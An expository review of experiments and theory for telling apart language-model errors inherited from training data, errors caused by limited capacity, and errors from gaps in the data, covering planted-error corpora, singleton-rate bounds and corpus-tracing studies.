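# Experimental designs for separating data-inherited errors from capacity-limited errors in neural networks

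## Two sources of error and what each predicts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of words, but they still produce false statements.

Some of a network's false statements come directly from its training text. Many people have written that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and a network that has learned their writing well will repeat the claim. Other errors arise because the network is too small, had too little training, or has too little computation available to reach the right answer. The usual example is a wrong product of two long numbers. Better data should correct the arthritis claim but not the multiplication. Making the network bigger should fix the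 multiplication, though it may also make the arthritis claim more frequent. To find the cause of an error, researchers have planted mistakes in training text, swapped datasets between models, changed a network's size while keeping its data the same, compared its mistakes with people's, and looked inside it for a right answer that it does not give.

### How a language model learns its data

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, the software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

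Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics of how training fixes those probabilities. The training text, or corpus, defines a probability distribution; call it q. After the words "The capital of Australia is", some share of the corpus continues with "Canberra" and some share with "Sydney", and q consists of such shares. The model has a distribution of its own, f. Training changes the parameters so as to bring f close to q, and the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

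D(q‖f) = Σ q(x) · ln [q(x) / f(x)]

The sum runs over all possible continuations x. It is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Developers cannot compute it directly because they have only samples from q, so they minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln f over the tokens in the corpus. The log loss differs from the divergence by a constant that does not depend on the model's parameters.

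The formula has no term for truth. Baptista and colleagues note that if the family of models is rich enough to contain q, the best-fitting member is q itself, including the probability it gives to "Sydney". We can call this ideal the frequency-matching model, an imaginary model that gives each answer exactly the probability it has in the training data.

Real networks fall short of it, partly for lack of capacity, which is what a network can store and compute given its size and architecture. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training hundreds of small networks. Some were trained on random strings, which contain no pattern, so a network could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a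 range of 2 to 4 bits, because an earlier experiment with synthetic facts had found about 2. A network can also have too few computational steps to finish a calculation, which bits per parameter do not measure.

Training compute is the computation used to train a model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, the model introduced in that paper, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, for instance by writing out intermediate steps.

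Training usually comes in stages. Pretraining is the first, large round on general data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, selected dataset, which shifts the model towards a different distribution. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the parameters to raise a score that stands in for human preferences, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. After that stage, f is no longer trained to match q alone, which complicates any experiment on a commercial chatbot.

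### Where a wrong answer can come from

The distinction between copying an error and failing to learn goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), who introduced *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions, most of them aimed at popular misconceptions. They considered why GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, produced falsehoods. It gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, instead of 152,643, and they took this as a failure to generalise from the training data about multiplication. It also said that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. They called this an "imitative falsehood", a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that GPT-3 probably repeats common falsehoods because it is good at its training objective.

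A data-inherited error is one that a model makes because its training data contain it, so a perfect imitator of those data would make it too. A capacity-limited error is one that more parameters, training or computation would remove with the same data. Letter counting is a clear example of the second kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data did not cause DeepSeek-V3's errors.

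A third kind of error, the data-gap error, occurs when a model's data are correct but contain too little to settle the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They list all three causes of error, as "arbitrary facts", "poor models" and "garbage in, garbage out", but they prove their theorems for an error-free corpus, so they don't treat inherited errors formally.

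Gaps and capacity limits are easy to confuse, because both can leave a model guessing at a fact. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a bound that keeps them apart. Suppose there are N questions, each with one of K possible answers picked at random. The model sees M of the questions with their answers during training, and it has B bits of memory. Its error rate is then at least

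(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible when each answer gets r bits of storage. The part with δ is the cost of limited capacity, and the rest is the cost of the gap. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. Now take 96 questions. A model that saw 48 of them can store all 48, must guess at the others, and gets at least 45% of the whole set wrong. A model that saw all 96 has only 1.67 bits for each, and the formula gives a floor of about 26% even though its data lacked nothing. The answers are random by design, so the bound suits things like birthdays and has little bearing on arithmetic.

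Models can make capacity-limited errors about random facts with high confidence, so hesitancy is not a reliable way to spot these errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory and perfect data does best by giving high confidence to some false claims rather than by abstaining. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, show that when true claims are rare among the plausible ones, a model that accepts every true claim and retains R nats of information per fact must also accept at least a fraction e^−R of the false ones, or about 5% at R = 3.

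A pretrained model that could give the right answer may stop giving it after further training. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, fine-tuned models on sets of answers with a controlled share of false ones, and found that the models learned to give false answers to questions they could have answered correctly. Retraining on clean data restored most, but not all, of the lost performance. These errors come from the fine-tuning data, so searching the pretraining corpus would not reveal their source. Rewards can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well on them end up encouraging guesses.

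Whether a perfect imitator of the corpus would also make an error depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which a temperature setting can sharpen or flatten. If a wrong one-token answer has probability 10% in the corpus and the right one has 90%, a model that matches those frequencies gives the wrong answer one time in ten when sampling at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding.

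Whether an error is inherited or capacity-limited does not determine whether it counts as statistical bias or variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) puts the same question to a fixed model many times and splits its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. If a corpus contains conflicting answers, a model that samples them at their corpus frequencies will vary between attempts, even though all of its errors are inherited. A small network that lacks the capacity to multiply correctly can give the same wrong product every time under greedy decoding, so its error is all bias.

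### Why the errors do not simply add up

Take one question with one true answer. The log loss on the truth splits exactly into two terms:

−ln f(true) = −ln q(true) + ln [q(true) / f(true)]

The term −ln q(true) is the loss of the frequency-matching model, and it is large when the corpus rarely gives the true answer. Imperfect imitation adds the term ln [q(true) / f(true)], which is negative whenever the model gives the true answer more probability than the corpus does.

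An invented example shows what follows. A question has a right answer A, a popular misconception B and a stray wrong answer C.

| Answer | Corpus, q | Small model, f |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 36% |
| B (misconception) | 60% | 34% |
| C (other error) | 10% | 30% |

Under greedy decoding the perfect imitator answers B and is wrong, while the small model answers A and is right. On the truth, the imitator's log loss is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 nats. The small model's is −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02, because its imitation term is ln (0.30/0.36) ≈ −0.18. Yet the small model is the worse imitator. Its divergence from the corpus is

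0.3 · ln (0.30/0.36) + 0.6 · ln (0.60/0.34) + 0.1 · ln (0.10/0.30) ≈ 0.18 nats

against zero for the perfect one. (That this figure matches the 0.18 above is a coincidence of rounding.)

The small model's correct answer is little evidence of skill, because its divergence is only slightly below the roughly 0.20 nats of a model that gives each answer a probability of one third. Simply blurring q by mixing it with a uniform distribution would not produce that answer, since this raises A to at most 33.3% and always leaves B more likely. For A to win, the small model must fail to learn the misconception in particular, perhaps because B depends on a phrasing it has not learned to use, or A must come out ahead by chance.

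So one cannot subtract the inherited part of a model's error rate and attribute the rest to limited capacity. Here the inherited error alone makes the top answer wrong, and adding the capacity limit makes it right. A larger model trained on the same corpus will show the inherited error. An experimenter who corrects the corpus and checks only the small model's top answer could also be misled, since that answer was right before the correction and would probably be right after.

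This may seem to clash with the well-known formulas in which the parts of the loss do add up. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fits the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss of an ideal model of the text, the term in N is the price of finite size, and the term in D is the price of finite data and training. (A and B here are fitted constants.) Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a version that keeps only the larger of the two prices, so that the scarcer resource sets the limit. Neither price can be negative, because the formulas average over everything in the corpus, false sentences as well as true ones, and the average of ln (q/f) over q is the divergence. They measure fit to the text. A falsehood that every writer repeats adds nothing to E, since an ideal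 model predicts it perfectly. Once the yardstick is truth, the guarantee goes. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds that some terms in its general breakdown of model error can take either sign. As a result, the terms for a model's design do not in general set a floor under the total, though the term for representation error, which a vague prompt can cause, still does.

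Small models spread probability onto answers that their data never contained. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks of several sizes on mathematical problems with no false rule in the corpus, then compared the probability of the right answer with that of a fixed set of wrong ones. The right answer received 99.7% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million. In that corpus, the spread could only take probability away from the right answer, but in a corpus where most writers are wrong, it would take probability away from their error.

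### What each source predicts

The definitions imply different outcomes for four kinds of experiment. These are deductions, and any of them could fail when someone runs the test.

| Source of error | Correct the data, keep the network | Enlarge the network, keep the data | Compare with human errors | Read the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-inherited | Error disappears | Error stays or becomes more frequent | Same items and same wrong answers as the people who wrote the corpus | Right answer may be present, if the corpus also contained it |
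| Capacity-limited | Error stays | Error becomes rarer | Errors follow what is hard for the network | No finished right answer |
| Data-gap | Error stays until someone adds the missing facts | Error mostly stays | Errors gather on facts that few people recorded | No right answer |

Correcting the training data is the most direct test of whether an error is inherited, but it works only if the network can learn the corrected version. If the truth is harder to represent than the misconception, a capacity-limited error can replace the inherited one on the same question, and the score may barely change.

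Lin and colleagues predicted that larger models would make fewer mistakes like the failed multiplication and more imitative falsehoods, a pattern they called inverse scaling. They also noted that this pattern could mislead, because larger models might stumble over a question's wording for reasons unrelated to imitation. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, the term for missing facts does not contain B, so extra memory does not change it. Real facts are less random than those in their analysis, so a larger network may infer some missing facts.

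When comparing a model with people, the most important evidence is the error profile, meaning which items each gets wrong and which wrong answers each gives. Matching error rates alone are weak evidence of copying. If people choose wrong answer B over wrong answer C by six to one and the model does too, copying is a natural explanation, but the same match would appear if the problem misleads any reasoner in that direction.

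The last column concerns activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, which researchers can read with probes (small classifiers trained for the purpose). A model that has learned both A and B from a divided corpus could carry traces of A while answering B. If the corpus contained only the misconception, there would be no trace of A to find. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a related case in *Overthinking the Truth*, with the false examples in the prompt instead of the training data. They read off the answer that each layer would have given. Early layers behaved much the same after false examples as after true ones, and accuracy fell only beyond a certain layer. Errors learned in training may not follow this pattern, because the falsehood is then in the parameters from the first layer on. A hidden right answer would not by itself show that the error came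 from the pretraining corpus, because fine-tuning on false answers, as in Cho's experiment, could leave the same trace.

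## Errors from data that are correct but incomplete

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for someone's birthday, and a search of its training corpus doesn't find that false date. The model probably did not copy the error, but the network was not necessarily too small, because the corpus may not contain the person's birthday at all. Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that a model that fits a finite corpus in the usual way can be expected to produce false statements even if every statement in the corpus is true.

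### From writing statements to judging them

The proof links writing statements, as language models do, to judging whether a given statement is valid, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A model that made few errors in writing could also judge validity well, so where validity is hard to judge, a model must make errors when it writes.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. As before, q is the corpus distribution, which here gives errors no probability, and f is the model's distribution. Half of the judging test consists of valid statements drawn according to q, and the other half of errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if f gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Write err for the probability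 that the model writes an error, and err_judge for its share of mistakes on the test. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between f and q in the total probability of the accepted statements.

The factor of 2 arises because the test is half valid statements and half errors. Each error the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects valid statements that have a total probability of r in the corpus, those statements make up r/2 of the test. The model assigns a total probability of at least r − δ to all rejected statements, valid or not. At most |V|/|E| of that goes to valid statements, because each rejected statement gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

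Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower its log loss, so training tends to reduce the imbalance. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense. A model that only reproduced random training examples would make no errors, but it would give no probability to true statements outside the corpus, so its δ would be large.

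### What makes judging hard

Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern, so the birthdays in a model's training data don't help it judge others. In other cases there is a pattern but the model cannot represent it. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The model's only input is "out of", so it must give the same probabilities for the next word in both sentences, and it errs at least half the time however much correct text it was trained on. This is a capacity-limited error, since a model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid it.

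Kalai and colleagues add two further causes of error. Some problems, such as breaking a code, are too hard to compute. A prompt can also be unlike anything in the training data, as when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They also expect errors in the corpus to raise the error rate above the bound. The bound covers every source of difficulty at once, so one cannot identify the cause from an error rate alone.

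### Birthdays that occur once

For facts without a pattern, a corpus's singleton rate gives an estimate of the error rate. A question is a singleton if it occurs with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. In a corpus of ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two strangers, the rate is 2/10, although half the people appear only once.

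Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, or 364 for a birthday. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The "about" matters for small corpora. With a million examples and δ at zero, the floor is only 7.7%, and with 100 million it is 18.0%. They also show that a calibrated model can do nearly this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger case.

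The proof places the model's errors on birthdays it has never seen. A model can memorise a birthday it has seen once (a singleton), and the singleton rate only estimates how often questions about unseen birthdays will come up. If we remove one example at random from the corpus, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact occurred once, so the chance of meeting a new fact is roughly the singleton rate. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Nothing in the training data bears on an unseen birthday, so the right date might as well be drawn at random after training, and the model can do no better than guess.

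The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which is picked at random, independently of the others, and can be written only one way. It also assumes that the corpus has no errors and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Real facts are often less random, which would lower the floor. Real corpora also contain errors and many wordings of the same fact, which would raise it. The result also needs a small δ, so it applies to base models. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. According to a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not remove most such errors from a base model.

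A larger network trained on the same corpus has the same lower limit on its error, as in the bound of Wang and colleagues, so these are data-gap errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data gaps. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can combine parts of different training records. With the total fixed at 10,000, a higher singleton rate also means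 more distinct records to combine. Models that used more of the preceding items made fewer errors, so some of the errors were capacity-limited.

They then fine-tuned larger language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. False statements in freely generated text fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition added no facts, but it made the model overconfident about some facts it had already seen and so less likely to guess. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The rate of such errors therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the gaps in the data.

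### Counting facts in a real corpus

With a real corpus, researchers can count how often a fact occurs and compare the count with the model's accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on rare facts as persistent even though scaling has improved average performance.

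A low count of documents containing a fact does not show whether a model's error comes from a gap in the data or a limit on its capacity. If the corpus contained even one document with the answer, the fact was available to learn, and a larger or longer-trained model might have retained it. To address this, *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions by whether the corpus contained the answer, then examined the models' answers and internal states. It used OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training corpus is public.

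For the "seen" questions, they took passages from the web, Wikipedia and academic papers in the corpus, and had another language model write four-choice questions about them. They counted how often each entity's exact name appeared in the corpus and compared frequent entities with those that appeared only once. The "unseen" questions concerned events after 25 March 2025, the cutoff they set for OLMo 2. To remove questions that older knowledge could answer, they asked all three models each question 11 times without the answer options and dropped any that a model ever answered correctly. They ran separate tests on school maths problems from GSM8K, some of which were in the training data.

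| Accuracy (%) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Entities that occur once | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| Current events, filtered | 32.9 | 36.4 | 43.8 |
| Current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| Maths problems in the training data | 21.5 | 70.7 | 79.9 |
| Maths problems not in the training data | 17.8 | 64.9 | 75.6 |

Guessing would score 25% on the four-choice questions. The maths rows are for versions of the models trained without reinforcement learning. These models had to produce the answer themselves.

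The largest model scored almost 15 points higher than the smallest on entities that occur once in the corpus. The corpus contained the answers, so if the models were trained on the same text, at least that part of the smallest model's errors was capacity-limited. The effect of size was even stronger in maths, where it mattered far more than whether a problem was in the training data. Each model scored only 4 to 6 points lower on missing problems, because a rule learned on some problems works on others.

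Ye and colleagues conclude that a model's factual reliability is fundamentally determined by its exposure to the data, not its size. The results on unseen questions support this less firmly than the headline figures suggest. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their filter selects questions these models fail. Without it, the largest model answered 60.5% of the current-events questions correctly. It can hardly have learned those answers in training, so it must have inferred some of them from older information or from the wording of the options. On a second set of news questions, from RealTime QA, accuracy was slightly higher with the filter than without it (43.6% against 41.8% for the largest model), which is hard to explain if the filter only removed easy questions.

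They also argue that the models store many rare facts that they fail to give as answers. For entities that occur once, the smallest model had a probe score of 84% and an accuracy of 54%. These numbers are not comparable, because the probe score is the average probability that a classifier assigns to the correct answer, while accuracy is the share of right choices among four. A fairer comparison uses another of their probes, which picks one of the four options. It was right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 79% for the largest, whose own accuracy was 68%, so the gap falls from 22 points to 11. However, the same probe scored 67% and 75% on the unfiltered current-events questions, although the models had not been trained on text about those events. It may be detecting which option sounds plausible as much as which fact the model has stored.

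The models were also worse at judging whether their own answers were correct on unseen material. The largest model judged 84% of its answers correctly on academic questions from the corpus and 53–55% on the filtered unseen questions, where guessing would score 50%. On the unfiltered unseen questions, it judged 64–67% correctly.

### How many facts fit in a network

A network can also make errors because its corpus holds more facts than it can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured factual knowledge on controlled datasets and found that networks can store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Morris and colleagues report 3.6 bits per parameter, but for text that the network needed only to reproduce, not to answer questions about.

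The number of facts a model can store is its number of parameters times the bits stored per parameter, divided by the bits per fact. A random birthday takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits if the model is only asked about people whose birthdays it was trained on.

| Parameters | Birthdays at 2 bits per parameter | Birthdays at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 235,000 | 423,000 |
| 7 billion | 1.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
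| 32 billion | 7.5 billion | 13.5 billion |

A million-parameter network can't store 500,000 birthdays, so it must get some wrong even if it sees each one a thousand times. If it had to learn only 100,000, a lack of storage would not explain its errors.

These are upper limits. A model that must also reject false claims about each fact needs more capacity, about 10 bits per fact to keep false acceptances to one in a thousand, by the bound of Xu and colleagues. General rules also take up capacity. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on facts about invented entities and rules for combining them, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. They raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of training facts fixed. At a given size, networks with more rules to learn accepted more false facts, though larger networks were less affected. Guo and Li argue that language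 and reasoning take precedence over random facts because they do more to reduce the training loss.

A network can miss a fact that was in its corpus while it still has room to store it, because it does not fill its storage in a single pass through the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes. It also matters when in training the fact appears. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that, and that they gradually forget early material unless they see it again.

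An experimenter who builds a synthetic corpus knows how many facts it contains and can keep that number well below the model's capacity. Nobody knows how many bits of arbitrary fact a web corpus contains, so the calculation cannot show whether a commercial model has reached its capacity.

### Tracing an error to its source

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the OLMo models, trillions of tokens, while the user waits. The tool highlights the parts of a response that occur word for word in the corpus and shows the documents that contain them. The search is fast because the developers sorted every starting point in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it.

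If a search of the training corpus finds a false claim that the model repeats, the model could have copied it, but it may have reached it another way. For instance, schoolchildren and small networks could make the same multiplication mistake. A corpus with enough homework will then contain the wrong product whether or not the network learned it there.

Failing to find an error in the training data does not rule out the data as its source. An exact search misses paraphrases, and a model can combine pieces of different documents into an error. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces false answers to associations between word sequences in Dolma, a public training corpus. In one example, a model's list of singers born in New York includes some who were not. Such an error could arise from true sentences alone, if enough of them mention the singer and the city together. It would then come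 from the data even though no document contains it, and a model that imitated the corpus perfectly might not make it.

To show that a model copied an error, one has to know what it would have answered without the text in question. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) covers methods that estimate this from the finished model, such as influence functions, which approximate the effect of leaving out a training example. It also covers markers that developers insert into the corpus before training and can recognise later. A more direct test is to train one model on the clean corpus and another on the same corpus with a known error added, then compare the two.

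## Training on corpora with planted errors

A planted error is a false statement that experimenters put into a training corpus, so that they know its form and how often it occurs. They train one network from scratch with the planted errors and another without them, then test both on the same questions. If only the network trained with the errors repeats them, it got them from the data. If the network trained without them also gets a question wrong, the planted errors can't explain that mistake, and the likely causes are limited capacity or a gap in the data.

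### Building the two corpora

Changing only one property of a corpus is hard. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts in language models, generated biographies of 2,000 people and gave half of the people a second biography that contradicted the first. It made the clean corpus by deleting the second biographies, which also made that corpus shorter. The two models therefore differed in both the amount and the consistency of their training text about those people. Replacing each deleted biography with a rewording of the true one would keep the length equal, but the clean corpus would then state the true facts about those people twice as often as the contradictory one.

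Training from scratch matters because a pretrained model already has preferences learned from earlier data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people. Neither set was true, and both occurred equally often. When one set was written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability in 63.9% of tests. It favoured correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text in 59.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that models favour features that accompanied agreement between texts in their earlier data, and they were able to create a new preference by making one group of invented newspapers agree with most of the other texts. An experimenter who wrote the planted errors in sloppier prose than the truths could therefore easily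 mistake a stylistic preference for a preference for truth.

Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, describe a way to plant errors in small pretrained models. They first fine-tune a model on the correct sums of all 81 additions of two numbers from 1 to 9, then fine-tune a copy on one fixed wrong answer to each. If the model gave the right sums after the first step, it had the capacity for them, so wrong sums after the second step come from the new data. They also pair every false rule, such as adding 18 to each sum, with a control corpus whose answers cover the same range but follow no rule. The control model's score on additions held out of training is the rate at which a model gives the rule's answer by chance.

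### Random errors and false rules

Krestnikov studied planted mathematical errors in more than 500 training runs. The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. A program writes out each solution step by step, and algebra software checks it. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, and half of the solutions are incorrect.

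The wrong solutions contain either random errors, which differ unpredictably from case to case, or coherent errors, which follow one false rule for each type of problem. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands to 6x + 15 − 4x, which simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might change the last step to give 2x + 11. A coherent error might come from applying the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c to every problem of this type, which here gives 6x + 5 − 4x, or 2x + 5.

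Krestnikov expected networks to treat random errors and coherent false rules differently because training is related to data compression. A network with a low log loss predicts its corpus well, and text that is easy to predict has a short description. The rules of algebra are short and cover every right solution. A false rule is equally short, but a list of random errors grows with the corpus. A network should therefore learn the true rules more easily than random errors, but no more easily than a coherent false system.

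The main networks have the same basic design as GPT-2, read text one character at a time, and range from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Krestnikov trained each for 5,000 steps and repeated most runs with four seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters, so the spread in results between seeds shows how much of a result could be luck.

### Why pairwise accuracy misleads

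The first version of the study, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, relied mainly on pair accuracy, the share of test problems for which the network assigned a higher probability to the right solution than to a paired wrong one. With random errors, pair accuracy was 83.1% for the smallest networks and 89.1% for the largest. With coherent errors, it was 47.2% and 51.4%. Even the smallest networks seemed to filter out random errors.

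But a model with no preference for truth can score even higher on this test. Suppose half of the solutions in a corpus are right and the wrong half is spread evenly over N false forms. The frequency-matching model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each false form 0.5/N. If N is 1, the two are tied. If N is 2 or more, the right answer is more probable than each false form, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives false answers the same total probability as the corpus does.

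The same calculation works for other mixtures. If a share p of the solutions is right, the right answer beats each false form whenever

p > (1 − p)/N, or N > (1 − p)/p

The right solution is more common than any single false form when 20% of solutions are right and the errors are split evenly among five false forms, or when 10% are right and the errors are split among ten. A model that perfectly imitates a corpus that is 90% wrong can therefore give the right solution a higher probability than the false one in every test pair, provided that the errors are varied enough.

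To remove this effect, Krestnikov listed every false form that the corpus generator could produce for a problem and compared the right answer with all of them together:

aggregate share = f(right) / [f(right) + f(false₁) + … + f(falseₙ)]

When half of the solutions are right, the frequency-matching model scores 50% on this measure whatever the number of false forms.

The change of measure overturned one of the first version's main findings. In that experiment, each type of problem had a pool of false rules, and each wrong solution followed one of them, picked at random. These are the results for the smallest networks:

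| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy (%), first version | Aggregate share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 82.8 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 88.3 | 38.7 |

The aggregate share does not rise as the false system becomes harder to compress. In the first version, Krestnikov cited the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that networks favour truth more strongly in that case, but later withdrew the claim. A separate series also showed no overall rise at 86 million parameters, where the share was 55.6% with 1 false rule, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

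The revision also drops the claim that networks still prefer truth when only 10% of the solutions are right, because the evidence was pair accuracy against many false forms. It also drops the claimed link between preference and compressibility. Across nine kinds of corpus, pair accuracy had a correlation of 0.67 with the difference in how well ordinary file compression worked on right and wrong solutions, but four of the nine had several false rules, and vote-splitting had inflated their accuracy. The study keeps compression as a possible explanation of the results, though they do not measure it directly.

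### The results that survived

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus: pair accuracy (%) | Random errors, main corpus: aggregate share (%) | Random errors, second corpus: aggregate share (%) | Coherent errors, second corpus: aggregate share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
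| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigns right answers 59.0% of the probability it divides between them and random errors, nine points more than their share in the corpus. Measured by pair accuracy, the advantage had appeared to be 37 points. Training on the second corpus produces almost the same share at that size, and the advantage is already visible at 12 million parameters. Krestnikov regards the effect as established only at 86 million, where it appears with both corpora.

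Networks trained on coherent errors score close to 50% at every size. Some scores are slightly lower, partly because the wrong solutions are on average about half a character shorter, and shorter texts tend to get a higher probability. When both solutions are equally long, the scores are 46.7–49.3% with the main corpus and 49.3–49.9% with the second. The networks learn the false rules about as well as the true ones, and adding parameters does not help, so these errors are data-inherited.

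Adding evidence against a false rule did not help either. In the first version, Krestnikov added observations to the corpus that contradicted the rule's predictions, such as a count of 50 items after the rule predicted 40. Pair accuracy stayed at about 49%. Vote-splitting is not a concern here, because each problem has only one false form. The false rule's errors were always regular, so a network could learn the discrepancy as one more rule.

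### What the clean corpus adds

The smallest network's share of 18.6% in the main corpus is better explained by limited capacity than by a preference for random errors over the truth. In Krestnikov's clean-corpus results, the largest network scored 99.7%, while the smallest averaged 64.1% across two seeds (59.7% and 68.5%). These networks trained on the problems from the series with 1 to 64 false rules, without the wrong solutions. The scores compare the right answer with about 18 false forms per problem.

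The smallest network was not trained on any false rules, so the 36 points it loses are capacity-limited error. The same network scores 95.1% when the correct form is compared with only one false form per problem. Pair accuracy misses most of this error because each false form gets only a little of the probability.

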